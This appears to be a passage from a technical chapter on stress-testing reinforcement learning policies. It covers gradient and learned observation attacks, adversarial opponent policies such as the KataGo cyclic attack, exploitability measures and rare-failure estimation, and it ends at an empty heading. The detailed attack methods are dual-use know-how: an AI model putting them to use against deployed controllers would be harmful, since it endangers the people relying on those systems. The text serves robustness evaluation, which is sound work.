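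But an ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. A change of 0.001 disappears when the software rounds to the nearest step, and according to the 2017 paper, the attacked images then look the same as the originals. An attacker therefore couldn't deliver this attack through a camera and would have to alter the numbers inside the computer, after the software has converted the image.

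A neural network is not linear, so the gradient at the true observation may be a poor guide further away. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls back any input that has moved by more than ε. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common version that starts from a slightly randomised copy of the observation and takes N steps of size ε/N. In the 2020 experiments, ten steps with ε set to one brightness level reduced a DQN policy's Pong score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum.

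### Large changes of action and harmful ones

When actions are continuous, there is no single wrong action to aim for. The *maximal action difference* attack (MAD), also from Zhang and colleagues in 2020, looks for the false observation that changes the policy's behaviour most. A PPO policy for continuous control usually draws its action from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and fixed covariance Σ. The attacker then maximises

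(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)),

the squared distance between the intended action and the induced one, measured against the policy's own randomness. At ŝ = s the distance is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and a plain gradient search would never start. The researchers add random noise to the steps to get it moving.

The argument for MAD is a theorem in the same paper: the loss from the best attack is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. That change is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward, while the largest possible loss is 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore uninformative unless an attack changes the action probabilities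 by less than about 1%. The theorem is a sensible reason to train policies whose behaviour stays steady, but it doesn't show that the attack that changes the action most is the worst. For example, an attack that makes a tank controller shut the valve completely instead of leaving it half open changes the action a great deal but doesn't cause a flood.

A better objective is to cause harm. Pattanaik and colleagues introduced the *critic attack* in 2018, which uses an estimate of the action value Q to search for the false state ŝ that minimizes Q(s, π(ŝ)). The first argument must be the true state s because the false reading changes only the action. The original attack used the false state in both positions, and Zhang and colleagues found that correcting this made the attack more successful.

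The estimate of Q usually comes from the tested policy's own training, which causes two problems. First, if the estimate is poor, the attack fails and the policy looks robust. Second, PPO learns only the state value V, not Q, so some attackers have minimised V(ŝ) instead. This finds an observation with a low estimated value, which doesn't necessarily make the policy act badly.

*Robust Sarsa* avoids both problems by learning a new Q for the frozen policy. The attacker runs the policy and records each sequence of state s, action a, reward r, next state s′ and next action a′ (hence the name Sarsa). It then trains a network to bring Q(s, a) close to r + γQ(s′, a′). A second loss term penalises large differences between Q(s, a) and Q(s, â) for actions â very near a. Without it, the estimate may contain sharp dips that don't correspond to real harm, and the gradient would lead the attacker into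 them. Once Q is trained, the attacker changes ŝ step by step to make Q(s, π(ŝ)) as low as possible.

### Why the attacker has to plan

Even a perfect Q-function can mislead an attacker, because it gives the expected return if the policy acts undisturbed from the next step on, and a real attacker can interfere again.

Suppose the tank's level is midway between the marks, two decisions remain, and the attacker can cause any valve setting at each. As before, the controller gets one point for a level between the marks and loses 1,000 for an overflow. Closing the valve immediately lowers the level below the lower mark, while opening it raises the level to just under the upper mark.

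| First action | Reward now | Next reward without attack | Next reward under the worst attack | Total under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Open | 1 | 1 | −1,000 | −999 |

An attacker who minimizes the immediate reward makes the policy close the valve. An attacker who picks the action with the lowest Q-value does the same, because closing leads to 0 + 1 = 1 point if nobody interferes afterwards, while the other two actions lead to 2. Under either attack, the policy's total reward is 0. An attacker who plans ahead makes the policy open the valve, which doesn't lower the reward yet, and then open it again.

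In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call the first kind of attacker myopic and prove that the common gradient attacks can miss the strongest attack.

An attacker can learn to plan by directly solving its own decision problem, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2021. Their attack, which later papers call SA-RL, trains a second neural network by reinforcement learning. At each step, this network receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ. The software clips s + Δ to the permitted set and passes the result to the tested policy, which acts. PPO trains the attacker on records of s, Δ, the next state and the reward with its sign reversed. The method needs a simulator and the policy's rewards, both of which an evaluator has, but not the policy's weights.

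SA-RL scales poorly to large inputs because the attacker has to output one number for every input value. This is manageable for a robot with 11 readings but not for an image with thousands of pixels. Against a DQN policy that scored 46,278 points in the Atari game RoadRunner, SA-RL only reduced the score to 43,615, barely better than random noise.

PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues, splits the attack between a learned *director* and an *actor*. The director chooses a harmful action for the policy to take. The actor, a gradient search that needs no training, then looks for a false observation within ε of the true one that makes the policy take that action. (It is unrelated to the actor in actor-critic training.) With continuous actions, the search minimises the distance between π(ŝ) and the director's choice. On Atari, the director chooses from at most 18 actions, while SA-RL has to set tens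 of thousands of pixel values. If the actor can't induce the chosen action within the budget, the attempt does little harm and the director learns to choose something else.

With the same number of training steps as SA-RL, PA-AD reduced the RoadRunner score to 0. It also lowered a DQN policy's Pong score from 21 to −21 with an ε of 0.0002. This is a twentieth of one brightness level, so like the smallest FGSM attacks, it would work only inside the software. PA-AD needs the policy's gradients. SA-RL remains the better choice when the evaluator can only run the policy and has few inputs to attack.

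### Choosing the moment

All these attacks can interfere at every step. An attacker that can interfere only a limited number of times must also decide when to do so. An episode of L steps has 2^L possible sets of steps to attack, far too many to try.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed attacking only at steps where the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions differ by at least a threshold β. In Pong, this gap is small while the ball is far away, since it hardly matters where the paddle moves, and large when the ball is about to arrive. At the steps chosen for attack, the attacker looks for a change to the image that makes the policy take its least preferred action. Averaged over five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

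The rule takes little computation, but it still requires interfering at a quarter of the steps. For the tank, that would mean 900 false readings an hour, when the specification in the previous section allowed 60. The gap also measures how strongly the policy prefers an action, not how much harm the wrong action would do. In the two-step example, the decisive first interference causes no loss of reward by itself, so a rule based only on the present state could easily miss it.

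DQN poses a further problem because it outputs values, not probabilities. Lin and colleagues convert the values with the softmax function, which makes the result depend on the scale of the rewards. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the gap between their probabilities is 0.46. Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change the policy's behavior, but it raises the values to 20 and 10 and the gap to 0.9999. With β = 0.5, the attacker would attack the second version but not the first. An evaluator who compares policies should therefore set β separately for each, so that all of them face the same number of interventions.

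A learned attacker can also learn when to intervene, if it can choose to do nothing and its input includes the number of interventions it has left. It can then account for the limit and learn to save interventions for later.

Lin and colleagues also built an *enchanting attack*, which steers the policy into a state the attacker chooses. A video-prediction network forecasts what the screen will show after a given series of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 series, keeps the 400 that end nearest the target, samples new ones like them and repeats. The attacker then makes the policy take the first action of the best series and plans again from the new screen. For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the forecasts were less accurate.

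This kind of attack is better suited to testing a failure property than an attack on the return, because the target state can be the collision or overflow itself. But the experiment is a weak test of this use. The researchers picked the target states by running the game with random actions, so random play can already reach them, and a dangerous state may be much harder to reach.

### The same robots under better attacks

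The table shows the effect of the improvements on two simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. Hopper has one leg and 11 sensor readings, and Walker2d has two legs and 17. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes for one ordinary PPO policy per robot. In normalised units, the budget was 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. The PA-AD results come from Sun and colleagues and the others from the 2021 SA-RL paper.

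| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 2,869 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 |

The policies are the same in every row. The Hopper policy keeps two thirds of its return under random noise but a twentieth under PA-AD, so testing it with random noise alone would have overstated its robustness.

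The contrast is even sharper in the 2020 paper. Its Walker2d policy, probably a different one, scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 under random noise and 4,469 under the maximal action difference attack. An evaluator who ran only these tests would have put the loss at 3%. The Robust Sarsa attack reduced the same policy's score to 914, a loss of 80%.

Stronger attacks can also change how a policy fails. On Ant, a four-legged robot, Robust Sarsa made the robot stop moving, with a return of 268. SA-RL made it walk backwards, with a return of −872, and PA-AD reduced the return to −2,580. If failure means leaving the marked area, a robot that stops would pass the test, while one that walks backwards would fail.

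Policies trained to resist attacks also earned lower returns as stronger attacks were developed. SA-PPO, from the 2020 paper, is PPO with an added penalty for changing the action when the observation changes slightly. Its Hopper policy earned a return of 1,224 under the strongest attack of 2020, 1,076 under SA-RL and 856 under PA-AD. The drop was far larger for its Ant policy, from 2,511 under SA-RL, the strongest attack before PA-AD, to −1,296 under PA-AD.

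Progress was less steady than these figures suggest. In 2020, a combination of Robust Sarsa and maximal action difference reduced the SA-PPO policy's return on Walker2d to 2,076. In 2021, the best of six attacks, including SA-RL, reduced it only to 2,908. The two papers report the same clean return and spread, so they almost certainly tested the same policy, yet the newer results made it look safer. PA-AD then reduced its return to 1,042. The most likely explanation is how the attackers were set up, since Andam and colleagues stress that a learned attacker's strength depends heavily on its training settings.

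PA-AD is not always the strongest attack. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, SA-RL reduced an ordinary policy's score to −660, while PA-AD reduced it only to −356. Sun and colleagues also trained a Hopper policy against PA-AD itself. It scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under SA-RL, so a test with PA-AD alone would have overstated its robustness by about 1,000 points. In theory, both methods produce the worst possible attacker if training finds the best solution, but in practice training finds only a fairly good one. Each method misses attacks that the other finds, so an evaluator should run both and keep the lower score.

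### Which inputs to attack

Researchers have recently paid more attention to how an attack divides its disturbance budget among the policy's inputs. Zhang, Duan and colleagues had a simulated four-wheeled robot drive to a goal past several hazards. When they spread the disturbance evenly over all the inputs, the robot wobbled but reached the goal. It ran into hazards and never arrived when they concentrated the same total disturbance on the inputs that describe what is in front of it.

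This works only if the inputs share a common budget, as they do under the L2 norm. Suppose the policy with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 had another 97 inputs that don't affect its choice. An attacker who spread an L2 budget evenly over all 100 inputs would need an ε of about 0.57 to change the action, but one who concentrated it on the three that matter could do it with 0.087. Under the L∞ norm, each input has its own limit, so leaving the irrelevant inputs alone doesn't reduce the ε needed and just makes the attack harder to notice.

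The STAR attack learns a mask that reduces the changes to unimportant inputs. A second objective encourages the attacker to lead the policy into a wide range of states so that it reaches the vulnerable ones. Its developers report that STAR outperforms earlier attacks. Evaluators can also use the mask to show engineers which sensors most need protection or a backup.

### Agents with a learned world model

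The attacks described so far are designed for policies that react to the current observation or the last few images. DreamerV3 instead chooses each action based on an internal memory, which it updates with every new image. During training, it learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how its surroundings will develop, and uses it to practise on imagined episodes.

When a policy has memory, a single false image has less effect because the memory still holds earlier images. But once the memory is corrupted, the error can last for many steps. The same image can also lead to different actions depending on what came before, so the attacker's decision problem must include the memory in its state.

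*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is an attack on such agents that pushes in a consistent direction over time. Before the attack, CIVA takes 600 images from an undisturbed run and uses PGD to find the change to each image that most reduces the value the agent predicts for its situation. An image has 12,288 numbers, but the 600 changes resemble each other, and CIVA uses singular value decomposition to extract the 32 patterns that account for most of them. During the attack, it searches only for the best mixture of these patterns and blends each new mixture with the previous one, so that the disturbance changes smoothly.

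They compared it with five other attacks on a simulated walker and on Pong. Every attack had a budget of 24 brightness levels per pixel and began after 200 of the 1,000 steps. The figures are average returns:

| Attack | Walker | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 |
| Maximal action difference | 935 | 7 |
| Illusory (designed to be hard to detect) | 795 | 16 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17 |
| DAPGD (2025) | 773 | 19 |
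| UAP-RL (one fixed pattern) | 731 | 18 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 |

CIVA did the most damage in both tasks, but each average comes from only five episodes, too few for the small difference between CIVA and UAP-RL on the walker to mean much. UAP-RL is easier to carry out in reality because it adds the same pattern to every image and needs no computation during the episode.

The reported percentages can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues report an 86% loss in Pong because the score fell from 21 to 3. But Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so the agent lost 18 of a possible 42 points and still won on average.

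Agents with world models may not be much harder to attack than other agents, even though a DQN policy for Pong lost every point with a budget of one brightness level and DreamerV3 still won with 24. Attacks on agents with world models are at an early stage, and two features of this comparison probably favour DreamerV3. First, all the attacks are restricted to signals from the agent's own networks. PA-AD's director normally learns from the rewards of whole episodes, so PA-AD may be far from its full strength here. Second, CIVA uses the objective that Zhang and colleagues criticised in 2020. It searches for images that make the situation seem bad to the agent, and harmful actions are only a side effect.

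In a test of CIVA's components on the walker, CIVA reduced the return by 26%. PGD with the same objective reduced it by only 13%, even though it was not restricted to the 32 patterns and could have found any attack that CIVA could. PGD must therefore have missed stronger attacks within its budget, and CIVA may well be missing others.

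## Attacks through the behaviour of other agents

An observation attack requires access to the tested policy's inputs. Another agent in the same environment can change those inputs without such access, by acting. A pedestrian can change a car's camera image by stepping into the road, and a trader can change a rival's data feed by placing orders. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that ordinary actions can defeat policies that do well against normal opponents.

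### Training against a frozen policy

To build such an attacker, the evaluator freezes the tested policy's weights, runs the policy in the simulator alongside a second agent, and rewards the second agent whenever the tested policy fails. The second agent learns by trial and error, for example with PPO.

As in an observation attack, the frozen policy becomes part of the attacker's environment. If the attacker takes action b and the tested policy takes action a with probability π(a | s), the chance of reaching the next state s′ is

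p(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, b).

The attacker needs to play against the policy many times but doesn't need to know its weights. Gleave and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that the policy is frozen, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it.

In *self-play*, by contrast, both sides learn. The policy trains against copies or older versions of itself, or against an opponent that improves alongside it. This seems to build an adversarial test into training, and an idealised form of self-play converges to a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a policy at this equilibrium.

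Self-play with neural networks has no such guarantee. Training can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, or settle where no small change helps either side but a completely different strategy would. The policy also faces only the opponents that its own training run produces. If none of them lay down on the pitch, good results against them are no evidence of how the policy would react to an opponent who does.

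### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. There were four games:

- *You Shall Not Pass*: a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- *Kick and Defend*: a penalty kick with a kicker and a goalkeeper.
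- *Sumo Humans*: two humanoids try to make each other fall.
- *Sumo Ants*: the same contest between four-legged robots.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games. With the same change, the normal blocker's wins rose from 47% to 78%. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw it do, and hardly at all by physically obstructing the runner.

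Strangeness alone doesn't explain the result. A blocker that lay limp or moved at random beat the runner less than 1% of the time.

The attack was weaker in the sumo games. A humanoid that falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three tested policies fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than normal opponents did. The attacker performed poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the tested policy observes (15 joint positions instead of 24). That may be right, but a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

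Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's wins to around 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal one. Mixing both kinds of opponent into the retraining mostly fixed this, although the normal blocker still won about ten percentage points more often than before. The researchers then trained new blockers from scratch against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original had, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over them. The retraining had therefore removed one weakness, and anyone who tested the runner only against the old attacker would have wrongly judged it safe.

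### A superhuman Go program

These robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have reflected a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search that examines possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in *visits*, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

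The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, which the researchers call *gray-box* access. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. In its own tree search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started from random weights and trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions that searched more.

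Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers added a rule that forbids such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program and found a quite different attack, called the *cyclic attack*. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

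This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

Since nobody can compute perfect play in Go, every Go program must have some losing line. But KataGo's weakness was surprisingly crude, and finding it took surprisingly little computation, only 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. That is still about six years (2,223 days) on one V100 graphics processor, so an evaluator with a few days of computing time would probably have missed it.

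Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Humans transferred the attack far better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including a win after giving it nine free stones. Other players have since beaten several other programs in the same way. A low success rate for a transferred attack can therefore understate the danger, because a person who understands the attack can adapt it.

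### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The old attacker then won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used 32 search visits per move. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, which had continued for another year. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and retraining the program. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to use local patterns to judge whether a group of stones is safe, and that this fails for large groups. Each row of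 the table shows a new attack on a defended program.

| Defence | Attack | Visits by the program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
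| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from taking a stone back. The attack required 6% as much computation as training KataGo, while the separately trained attacker in the table required less than 5%.

The defences gave some protection. The program from the nine rounds beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, and the separately trained attacker had almost no success once the program searched more. But the attacker from the last round won 42% of games even against deep search. The network design clearly wasn't the only cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, or perhaps deep learning in general.

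The nine rounds also show that a failed attack can mislead an evaluator. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did rather badly against the programs they had trained on. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a successful defence, but the attacker from round 9 beat those same programs, even at high visit counts. The researchers conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

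Defending against a known attack takes little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defences, so Tseng and colleagues want faster ways to generate varied attacks. They also suggest training methods that use a population of strategies or approximate a Nash equilibrium, and defences that keep updating the program while it is in use. Such updates might work well, but the policy in use would no longer be the one the evaluator tested.

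### Measuring exploitability

*Exploitability* is the amount a policy loses, compared with perfect play, when it meets the opponent that does best against it. That opponent's strategy is the *best response*. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy π is

v* − min over opponents σ of v(π, σ),

where v(π, σ) is the average result of π against σ, and v* is the result that perfect play guarantees. (When the two players have different roles, the usual measure averages this loss over both.)

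In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, v* is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. Against a perfect opponent, who plays all three equally often, the same policy breaks even and its weakness doesn't show. Strong opponents don't necessarily expose weaknesses, because they play safely instead of trying to exploit anyone.

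*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect in Leduc poker, a miniature card game. A nearly perfect opponent won 0.72 points per game from a policy trained with A2C, while an opponent trained to exploit that policy won about 2.2.

Computing the exact best response requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible for Go or full-size poker. Timbers and colleagues instead learn an *approximate best response*. They freeze the policy and train an opponent that uses it in its tree search, much as in the KataGo attack. In two games small enough to compute the exact best response, the neural-network version found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability.

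The learned opponent can also miss much of a policy's exploitability. In a version of Texas hold'em with restricted bets, it found only 69% of the exploitability of a policy that always calls, whatever its cards, while an older method with a built-in poker rule found 99%. Against a policy that plays at random, the learned opponent found 99% and the older method 65%. The result of any one attacker is thus a lower bound on exploitability, and the bound may be loose even for a policy that a beginner could exploit.

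In games that end in a win or a loss, exploitability also fails to distinguish a strong chess program with one losing line from a program that always resigns, because both are maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose also reporting how much training the exploiting opponent needed. Tseng and colleagues use this as one of three standards. The other two are whether the policy makes losing blunders that a human would avoid and whether more computation during play overcomes the policy's weakness. For deployment, the amount of training seems the most useful of the three, because the operator can compare it with how much a real attacker could do.

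Trained opponents can also beat policies in games other than Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a PPO opponent against frozen Street Fighter policies until the opponent stopped improving. The opponent won more than half its games against policies from every training method tested, including methods designed for two-player competition.

### Attackers that explore

A learned opponent may also fail because it never finds the weakness. It usually gets a reward only at the end of a game, so if it loses all its early games, it has nothing to learn from. Most attackers explore by adding random noise to their actions, but small random changes to a robot's joint movements rarely lead to a new strategy.

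Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, pay the attacker a bonus for exploring. The method, called IMAP (intrinsically motivated adversarial policy), maximises

attack success + τ × bonus.

They tried four bonuses:

- *State coverage* rewards reaching a wide variety of states in the current round of training.
- *Policy coverage* rewards reaching states unlike any seen so far in training. The method judges this by the distance to the nearest states on record.
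- *Risk* rewards drawing the tested policy towards a chosen bad state. By default this is its starting position, so that a runner gets nowhere.
- *Divergence* rewards the attacker for behaving differently from its own past versions.

An attacker might collect bonuses instead of causing failures. To prevent this, the bonus weight τ starts at 1 and shrinks whenever an update makes the attack less successful.

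The policy-coverage bonus raised the attacker's success from 59.64% to 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass and from 47.02% to 56.96% in Kick and Defend. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing on the ground. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the bonus that rewards driving the tested policy into new states, success in that game fell back to about 60%. By their formula, most of the gain came from that part, although in their discussion they credit the part that covers the attacker's own states.

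It is unclear how much the bonus improves the attack. The 59.64% is for the method of Gleave and colleagues, who had reported 86% in the same game. They took the 86% from the best of five training runs, which probably explains some of the gap. If so, the bonus makes a good attacker easier to obtain without making the best attacker stronger. Zheng and colleagues point out that a real attacker can also train several times and keep the best result, so an evaluator should do the same.

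No bonus works on every task. Zheng and colleagues also used IMAP for observation attacks on robots that earn a reward only for reaching a goal. For a two-legged walker, the risk bonus reduced the average reward from 0.95 to −0.04, while policy coverage reduced it only to 0.63. For HalfCheetah, the risk bonus had no effect, while policy coverage reduced the reward from 0.98 to 0.04. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with policy coverage and then trying the others.

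In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the attacker's reward function. It proposes four candidates, reads the training results, and improves on the best one over four rounds. Further training then concentrates on the moments when a mistake by the tested policy would harm it most. This attacker won 85% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 91% in Kick and Defend. MADRID, from *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), uses less compute. It searches for a varied set of situations in which a policy fails, without training an attacker.

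### Are such opponents realistic?

These failures might still happen in real use, even though a person trying to stop a runner wouldn't lie down in a heap and a sensible Go player wouldn't play like KataGo's attacker.

If the tested policy will face real opponents, as in network defence, financial trading or fraud detection, any failure that an opponent can cause with permitted actions counts, however odd it looks. An intruder cares only whether a strategy works. A clean record is little reassurance. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they found before them. Once the attack was public, people were soon winning with it. It therefore matters how hard a failure is to find. An operator can make this harder by keeping the policy private and limiting how often outsiders can interact with it, though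 an attacker might still practise on a similar public system.

Driving is different because other drivers mostly want to avoid a crash too. Gleave and colleagues left driving out because even the best possible policy may be exploitable when agents need to cooperate. A driver determined to ram another car will often succeed, and such a crash is weak evidence about the other car's policy.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows how uninformative an unrestricted attacker can be. In a game where two agents collect coins together, an ordinary adversarial partner reduced every tested policy's score to zero by refusing to collect any. The researchers then required the partner to play rationally, which ruled out sabotage. The new partner exposed a weakness in one policy, which expected agents to pass each other clockwise. When its partner expected something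 else, both agents got stuck waiting for the other to move. This could easily happen between two agents that are trying to cooperate, so the weakness is worth fixing.

Jiang and colleagues tested driving policies in three motorway scenarios. Their attacker made the policy fail in 54% to 60% of episodes, compared with 27% to 33% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. But in another of their tests, the same policies failed in 39% to 43% of episodes when nobody altered their actions. If that is their normal failure rate, the policies drove poorly even without an attack, and the results are weak evidence about a policy good enough to be considered for deployment.

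For driving, the evaluator should restrict the attacker to manoeuvres that a careless or confused driver might make, and check whether a competent driver could have avoided each crash. The avoidable crashes are defects to repair. As with any search for failures, the attacker's success rate doesn't measure how often they would occur in traffic.

Testing against opponents that behave strangely but were not trained to cause harm takes fewer resources and is more relevant here. The limp and random opponents that almost never beat the runner won as many as 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend. For a robot that will share a pavement with the public, a result like that would be more worrying than losing 86% of games to a specially trained opponent.

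## Searching for rare failures and estimating their probability

The attacks described so far are designed to find the worst case, so they don't measure how often a policy would fail if nobody were trying to make it fail. An operator who expects failures only from weather, wear and chance needs to know that rate.

Both can be written with the same function. Let f(x) be the probability that the tested policy fails under conditions x, and let P(x) be the probability that those conditions occur in service. The worst case is the largest value of f(x). The failure rate is the average,

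p = Σ P(x) f(x).

Suppose the tank overflows only during storms or when the pumps restart after a power cut. There is a storm in one hour in 1,000, and the tank overflows in 2% of those hours. The pumps restart in another one hour in 1,000, and the tank overflows in 8% of those. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.08 = 0.0001, or one overflow in 10,000 hours. The worst case is a restart, with a failure rate of 8%, so someone who can cut the power on purpose needs an average of 12.5 attempts to flood the building.

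When an attacker chooses the conditions, their probability P(x) has no stable value, so the worst case is the right measure. The failure rate is more useful when nobody chooses the conditions, because an operator can compare it with the old controller's record and weigh the expected damage against the benefits. Evaluating an insulin pump requires both measures, because the pump is exposed to both accidents and attackers.

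### The rule of three

If a policy fails with probability p in each of N independent episodes, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pN reaches 3. So after N episodes without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N (the *rule of three*). A bound of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 episodes without a failure, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. For the tank, three million hour-long episodes would take 342 years, so most of the testing has to happen in a simulator.

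A policy's true failure rate must be well below the bound for the policy to have a good chance of passing. A policy whose true rate is half the bound completes the test without a failure only 22% of the time, and this rises to 74% if the rate is a tenth of the bound. A single failure in N episodes raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

The rule also assumes that conditions occur as often in testing as in service and that the policy stays the same. Replaying one storm a thousand times does not produce independent episodes. If the designers retrain the policy after a failure, the count restarts from zero.

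Measuring a failure rate takes even more episodes than bounding it. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a rate near 10^(−r) with an error of 10% takes about 10^(r+2) random samples. For a rate of one in a million, that is 100 million episodes, enough to see about 100 failures.

### Learning where failures are likely

Uesato and colleagues reduced these numbers by training a *failure predictor*, a neural network that estimates f(x). Their method has four steps:

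1. Keep records from the policy's own training. Each one contains the starting conditions, the stage of training, the amount of random exploration and whether the episode ended in failure.
2. Train the predictor on these records. In the driving task, the starting conditions are 12 numbers that determine the shape of the track. In the humanoid task, they are the body's initial pose.
3. To find a failure, draw 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 poses) and run the finished policy on the one that the predictor rates as most dangerous. Repeat with new draws until the policy fails.
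4. To estimate the failure rate, draw conditions at random but favour the dangerous ones, then correct for the bias.

The second step trains the predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the policy, which fell much more often. The final humanoid policy fell so rarely that collecting enough falls to train a predictor would have taken far more episodes than training the policy did. A predictor trained on earlier versions exaggerates the danger, but this doesn't affect the search or the estimate as long as it ranks the conditions correctly. For example, both would be unchanged if it overstated every probability tenfold.

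Records of failures from earlier in training can be a poor guide if the finished policy fails in new ways. For example, a tank controller might have learned to cope with power cuts early in training and lost the ability later. The old records would then direct the search towards storms rather than power cuts.

The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

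| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The gain is much smaller for estimation than for search, because only a search can stop at the first failure. Finding a fall took 77 hours of computing time with random testing and six minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it.

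Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, finding a failure this way usually took around 10,000 episodes. But for one of the five policies it took 220,000, more than random testing needed, because that policy had learned to handle every recorded case without becoming safe in general. A test suite made up of past failures can miss remaining failures for the same reason.

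### Importance sampling

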